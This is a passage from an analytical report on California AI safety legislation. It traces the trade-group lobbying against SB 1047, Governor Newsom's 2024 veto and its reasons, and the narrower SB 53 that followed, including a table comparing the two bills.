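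If Wiener was right about the bill's reach, the simplest version of the claim fails, because companies could not escape the law by moving. Encina wrote that other states might attract Californian companies because they already had AI clusters and would be cheaper to move to than other countries. It never considered whether a company that moved would still have to comply. Chamber of Progress's argument about perjury had the same gap, since a developer in Texas would have had to sign the same certificates.

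Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice, one of the bill's sponsors, added in *Setting the Record Straight* that companies had good reasons to stay. He quoted AnnaLee Saxenian, a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, who studies regional economies, as saying that Silicon Valley "isn't going away because of reasonable regulation that carries a small burden of compliance". Her opinion is informed, but it depends on the burden being small, and the trade groups argued that it would be large.

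Wiener's argument about location did less to answer Lofgren's other worry, that companies would not release their models in California. By his account, a company that withheld one model from Californians while selling them others would still have had to comply. It might have withheld the model anyway, to reduce the chance of causing harm in the state and being sued there. But a developer that published a model's weights could not have kept Californians from downloading them, so it would have had to accept the legal risk or not publish at all.

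The argument also does not rule out slower investment. If investors thought SB 1047 made frontier models a worse investment, they could have put less money into them everywhere. California had the most of this funding, so it would have lost the most even if no company moved.

An office in Austin would not have reduced a company's duties under the bill, which somewhat weakens the claim that growth would shift to other states. But executives may read a law as a sign of what a state will do next. CalChamber made this argument when it told Newsom that investors would see a "hostile environment for innovation". This may be the most defensible form of the claim that companies would leave, but it is also the hardest to test, because it concerns the state's reputation rather than the bill's provisions.

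### California after the veto

Newsom vetoed SB 1047, so nobody could observe its effects. The nearest substitute is Senator Scott Wiener's later law, SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. It requires the largest AI companies to publish their safety protocols and report the most critical safety incidents, according to *What They Are Saying*, from Wiener's office.

Leaving California to avoid AI safety rules has since become harder. New York passed its own law in 2025, and in 2026 Illinois passed one that requires third-party safety audits, according to Senator Scott Wiener's office. The trade groups had warned in 2024 that California would be acting alone. Texas, which ranked second in one of Encina's counts of AI job postings, is not among the states that followed California.

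In April 2026 the Pacific Research Institute reported that job growth in California was stagnant and that the number of private jobs outside health care was falling, while jobs nationally were still growing slowly. This is weak evidence about AI policy because it covers the whole economy, and the institute describes these problems as the expected result of departures that began years before Wiener wrote SB 1047.

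Figures for AI alone would be more relevant, but they could not settle the argument either. If California's share of AI companies, funding and jobs has grown since 2024, Wiener's critics could reply that SB 53 mostly requires disclosure, whereas SB 1047 would also have restricted which models companies could release. If the share has fallen, Wiener could point to housing costs, taxes or cheaper electricity elsewhere. SB 53 has also been in force for less than a year, and office leases often last much longer.

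Researchers would normally address this problem by comparing companies covered by a law with similar companies outside it. That would have been difficult with SB 1047 even if Newsom had signed it. According to Wiener, the bill covered every large developer that did business in California, so a rival based in Texas would have been under the same law.

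## August 2024 to 2026: the veto requests, Newsom's decision and the law that followed

The trade groups and their allies began asking Newsom to veto SB 1047 before the Legislature had finished with it. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the national business lobby, called the bill premature in a letter dated 22 August and said it would duplicate federal work (*U S Chamber of Commerce Newsom Letter SB 1047*, 2024).

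Six days later, as the Assembly prepared to vote, the Chamber of Progress coalition released its letter, which NetChoice posted. The signatories accepted that the bill's supporters had amended it "in good faith", but said the amendments could not fix a bill that regulated the development of models instead of their misuse. They also warned Newsom against copying Europe, and cited an EU official, Gerard de Graaf, as saying that the bill was essential to aligning California's AI policy with Europe's. They complained that CalCompute, the public computing cluster, had shrunk to a feasibility study.

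CalChamber's coalition sent Newsom its own veto request on 6 September. The coalition now had fourteen members, including the National Venture Capital Association and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group, which had also signed the other letter. CalChamber (2024) quoted Newsom's warning at a Berkeley symposium earlier that year about the danger "if we over-regulate, if we overindulge, if we chase a shiny object", and told him that SB 1047 "is precisely that bill".

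CalChamber also told Newsom it would instead support an executive order or a new bill in 2025, perhaps based on safety standards from the federal AI Safety Institute. He could therefore veto SB 1047 without rejecting AI safety rules altogether.

Chamber of Progress added an AI-generated rock song to the campaign, with the lyric "veto the chains that hold us down", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley*. More than 125 actors, directors and other entertainers signed a letter asking Newsom to approve the bill.

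### What the lobbying figures show

Google reported more than $10.7 million in California lobbying spending for the third quarter of 2024, the largest quarterly total by any organisation in a decade, according to CalMatters (2024). But $7 million of that went to CCIA and $2.75 million to the California Taxpayers Association. The two groups spent $9.7 million on media consulting and ran advertisements against two bills that would have made technology companies help pay for journalism.

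That leaves about $1 million for everything else Google lobbied on that quarter. Some of Google's spending went to fighting SB 1047, but nobody outside the company can say how much, because California requires companies to report only a quarterly total, not a figure for each bill.

Google and Facebook together spent nearly $800,000 from January to June lobbying on SB 1047 and dozens of other policies, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills* (2024). CCIA reported nearly $7.4 million for 2024, about $7 million of which came from Google. Adding Google's total to CCIA's would count that $7 million twice, as CalMatters (2025) warned. California also doesn't require lobbyists to disclose which offices or staff members they met, so the filings don't show who reached the governor.

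### The veto message and the letters

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September, a day before his deadline. He mainly criticised it for covering only the largest and most expensive models. Newsom (2024) wrote that smaller, specialised models might prove "equally or even more dangerous" and that the law could give the public a false sense of security.

CalChamber had been making this argument since March. In its veto request, it warned that developers could keep building cheaper but harmful models "unchecked". The Chamber of Progress coalition did not use the argument in its letter.

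Astral Codex Ten, a blog whose author supported the bill, claimed that nobody actually wanted to reject SB 1047 for doing too little about small models. CalChamber had given roughly that reason, but it called the bill both too broad and too narrow, and it didn't propose a law for small models. In 2024 it used the argument only as a reason to reject the bill.

Newsom also objected that the bill did not take into account whether a company used a model in a high-risk setting, for critical decisions or with sensitive data. Both coalitions had also asked the state to regulate uses instead of the technology itself, but they mostly wanted it to punish people who misused models. Newsom's criticism suggested rules for businesses that deploy models. Such rules could burden far more of CalChamber's members than SB 1047 would have, since few members would ever train a covered model.

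Newsom shared the groups' concern about innovation but did not predict that companies would leave California. He also did not mention open release, developers' liability for other people's misuse, the shutdown duty or the identity checks on cloud customers, all of which were in CalChamber's request.

Newsom disagreed outright with the groups on two major points. The Chamber of Progress coalition had called the harms "entirely theoretical", and CalChamber had written that the threats "in no way appear to be imminent". Newsom wrote that he disagreed with "those who say there's no problem here to solve". He also wrote that the state could not wait for a catastrophe and that "safety protocols must be adopted".

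CalChamber had also told Newsom that these were "global issues warranting federal solutions". He wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did not act, as long as it rested on evidence. He then cited the work of the AI Safety Institute, as CalChamber had.

Newsom's count of 32 leading AI companies in California matched the one CalChamber had publicised, but he didn't necessarily get it from CalChamber. The state's share of leading AI companies was already a common talking point, and he had used the same figure earlier that summer, according to KQED's *Newsom Vetoes Bill to Create First-in-Nation AI Safety Measures*.

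Senator Scott Wiener was unimpressed by Newsom's veto message. In his office's statement, *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, he summarised its criticisms as saying that the bill "doesn't go far enough, yet goes too far". He added that he would have welcomed the governor's input while he could still amend the bill.

### Why Newsom vetoed the bill

Some observers did not believe Newsom's stated reasons for the veto. In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, the blogger thezvi was willing to accept that Newsom thought the bill was harmful or had made a political calculation, but not that he thought it wasn't comprehensive enough.

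Newsom's earlier views explain much of his decision. He had built ties with technology executives since his time as a San Francisco supervisor and mayor, and he gave his warning in Berkeley months before CalChamber quoted it. In mid-September he told the audience at Dreamforce, a conference run by the software company Salesforce, that the bill could "have a chilling effect on the industry".

After the bill passed, Adam Kovacevich, the head of Chamber of Progress, predicted that Newsom would veto it, citing the governor's view of the industry rather than the group's lobbying. He told Pluribus News (*AI advocacy signals new tech industry lobbying chapter in California*) that Newsom saw the technology industry as a "crown jewel" of the state's economy and was "not interested in prioritizing attacks on tech".

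Wiener took a different view in late August, though not in direct response to Kovacevich. He said Newsom "gives bills a fair shake" and that he was confident the governor would do so again, according to KQED's *Pelosi Blasts California AI Bill Heading to Newsom's Desk as 'Ill-Informed'*. Wiener also said he had made many of the amendments to improve the bill's chances with legislators and Newsom.

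Newsom suggested that his decision was still open in September. He described SB 1047 to the Los Angeles Times as a bill where "it depends on who the last person on the call was". He may have said this to look open-minded, but if he meant it, personal access to him probably mattered more than a joint letter.

Investors and party allies had access to Newsom. Astral Codex Ten, relying on anonymous sources among the bill's supporters, named the investors Ron Conway, Reid Hoffman and Garry Tan as likely influences. Conway had helped organise the technology industry against the 2021 attempt to recall Newsom and had given $200,000 to the campaign. The Los Angeles Times also listed him among donors of more than $100,000, so his political tie to Newsom is well established. The claim that he lobbied against SB 1047 is weaker, because it comes from anonymous supporters of the defeated bill.

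Venture capital firms also seem to have enlarged the opposition. In the spring, legislative staff had listed far more supporters than opponents. Pluribus News, citing a Senate analysis, reported that by the end of August opponents outnumbered supporters by more than three to one among over 150 organisations and individuals. The two coalitions' veto requests had only 21 different signatories between them, so most of the opponents had signed neither. Landon Klein of the Future of Life Institute, which backed the bill, said investors had mobilised a network of AI companies.

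OpenAI, Google and Meta had opposed the bill in their own names, so Newsom could learn the largest developers' views without a trade association. Opposition from Pelosi, Lofgren and other Democrats in Congress gave him political cover that no business lobby could. CalChamber evidently saw the value of this, since it ended its veto request by quoting Pelosi's description of the bill as "well-intentioned but ill-informed".

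Opposition from the trade groups was not enough on its own to make Newsom veto a bill. In the same year, he signed one to limit addictive social media feeds for minors, which Chamber of Progress and NetChoice had both opposed. He had also been angry with NetChoice for suing over a 2022 law on children's privacy.

Thad Kousser, a political scientist at the University of California San Diego, offered an explanation in which the trade groups would have had more influence, as some of many industry opponents. He suggested in KQED's *California Blinks* that officials who could not predict the bill's effects may have heard "so many industry voices" calling it dangerous that a veto seemed safer.

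Most plausibly, Newsom was already wary of the bill, and AI companies, investors and members of his own party made it easier for him to reject. The trade groups gave him at least one argument that he used, about small models, though he could have heard it elsewhere. CalChamber (2024) thanked him for the veto and said it stood "ready to partner" on future rules for frontier models.

### From the working group to SB 53

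On the day of the veto, Newsom announced that a group of experts would advise the state on frontier AI, led by Fei-Fei Li, who had opposed SB 1047, Jennifer Tour Chayes and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar. In their final report, published in June 2025, they recommended a "trust but verify" approach, with more transparency, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers.

Wiener was already working on a new bill, SB 53. In April it contained only CalCompute and whistleblower protections, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). He added the transparency rules in July, citing the experts' recommendations, and narrowed them on 5 September. Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047.

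The new law kept the computing threshold and the published safety plan but dropped most of the provisions that could have stopped a company from releasing a model.

| Subject | SB 1047, final text | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Those whose models took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train, or were costly fine-tunes | Those whose models took more than 10^26 operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue |
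| Safety plan | Write, follow and publish, with redactions | Write, follow and publish, with redactions |
| Dangerous models | No release if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained | No ban; large developers publish summaries of their risk assessments |
| Shutdown capability | Required | Not required |
| Independent audits | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
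| Maximum penalty | 10 percent of training compute cost, 30 percent for a repeat | $1 million per violation |
| Whistleblowers | Employees, contractors and unpaid advisers | Employees responsible for safety risks |

SB 53 lets the state fine a large developer that breaks its own published plan, which makes the company's voluntary promises enforceable. The law does not specify what precautions developers must take, so a company can choose how much to promise.

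The opposition's influence is easier to trace in SB 53 than in the veto. Wiener narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns", according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). He removed audits that would have started in 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and took contractors out of the whistleblower protections. In *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, Winshell (2025) also reported that technology lobbying had weakened the bill. Neither source shows which group secured which change.

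Even so, the groups did not all take the same position:

- **Chamber of Progress** opposed SB 53, as did the Silicon Valley Leadership Group.
- **CalChamber, TechNet and CCIA** opposed it unless Wiener amended it further.
- **NetChoice** did not appear among the registered opponents.

Chamber of Progress repeated the warning about companies leaving, writing that uncertainty over abstract risks "could push critical AI development efforts out of state or abroad", in a letter quoted in the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025). It also criticized a $100 million computing-cost threshold that was not in the September text, probably because it had written about an earlier draft. It warned of heavy burdens on startups, though the bill required detailed safety plans only from companies with more than $500 million in revenue.

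CalChamber, TechNet and CCIA were more conciliatory. They thanked Wiener for his amendments and asked for 60 days to correct violations, stronger protection for trade secrets and clearer limits on responsibility for models that others had modified. They objected to a $1 million fine for what might be a "paperwork error".

They also asked him to cover smaller developers of powerful models, citing the Chinese company DeepSeek. The governor's experts had cautioned against thresholds based on a developer's size, so the three groups had a fair point. But the request fit poorly with CalChamber's warnings in 2024 about how much SB 1047 would hurt startups. The experts had also stressed independent evaluation of safety plans, which SB 53 no longer required after Wiener dropped the audits.

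Other associations joined the opposition, including the Business Software Alliance (2025) and the Consumer Technology Association (CTA). In August, CTA (2025) told Newsom that signing any one of several AI bills would probably lower California's place in CTA's own ranking of innovation-friendly states.

Anthropic supported SB 53, contrasting the bill's disclosure rules with the "prescriptive technical mandates" of the year before. The company said that it and other leading developers already did much of what the bill required.

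NetChoice was concentrating on other bills. On the day Newsom signed SB 53, Lilly (2025) published *One Big Beautiful Veto Request* on NetChoice's behalf, which asked him to veto five bills and did not mention SB 53. Lilly reminded Newsom of the SB 1047 veto and described two of the five bills, AB 1064 on companion chatbots for children and SB 7 on AI in the workplace, as "more of the same". He took his estimate that SB 7 would cost up to $1 billion a year from CalChamber.

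Newsom vetoed AB 1064 two weeks later. The bill's sponsor, Common Sense Media, blamed a "multimillion-dollar pressure campaign" by technology companies (*Big Tech Lobby Kills Critical Kids' AI Safety Legislation*, 2025).

### State bills in 2026 and federal pre-emption

In 2026, the California Legislature returned to AI at work by passing SB 947, which would bar employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or fire someone, according to *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). At the end of September, Newsom signed limits on the use of AI to fire, overrule or monitor workers, and gave unions most of what they wanted, according to *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* (Johnson, 2026). The new limits were a defeat for NetChoice if it still held the views it had expressed about SB 7.

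After the veto, CalChamber's *2025 California Business Issues* (2025) repeated that AI safety called for federal solutions and that separate state rules would undermine them. This is close to, but not the same as, an argument for federal pre-emption, in which Congress overrides state laws. In its veto request, CalChamber had offered to support a California bill modelled on federal standards, and TechNet and CCIA had signed that offer.

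SB 53 partly addresses this concern by letting the state accept compliance with a federal rule instead, if that rule is at least as strict. NetChoice relied more on the Constitution. Lilly argued that several of California's bills violated the First Amendment and pointed to NetChoice's lawsuits against similar laws in California and Colorado. A court can strike down a state law on those grounds without action by Congress.
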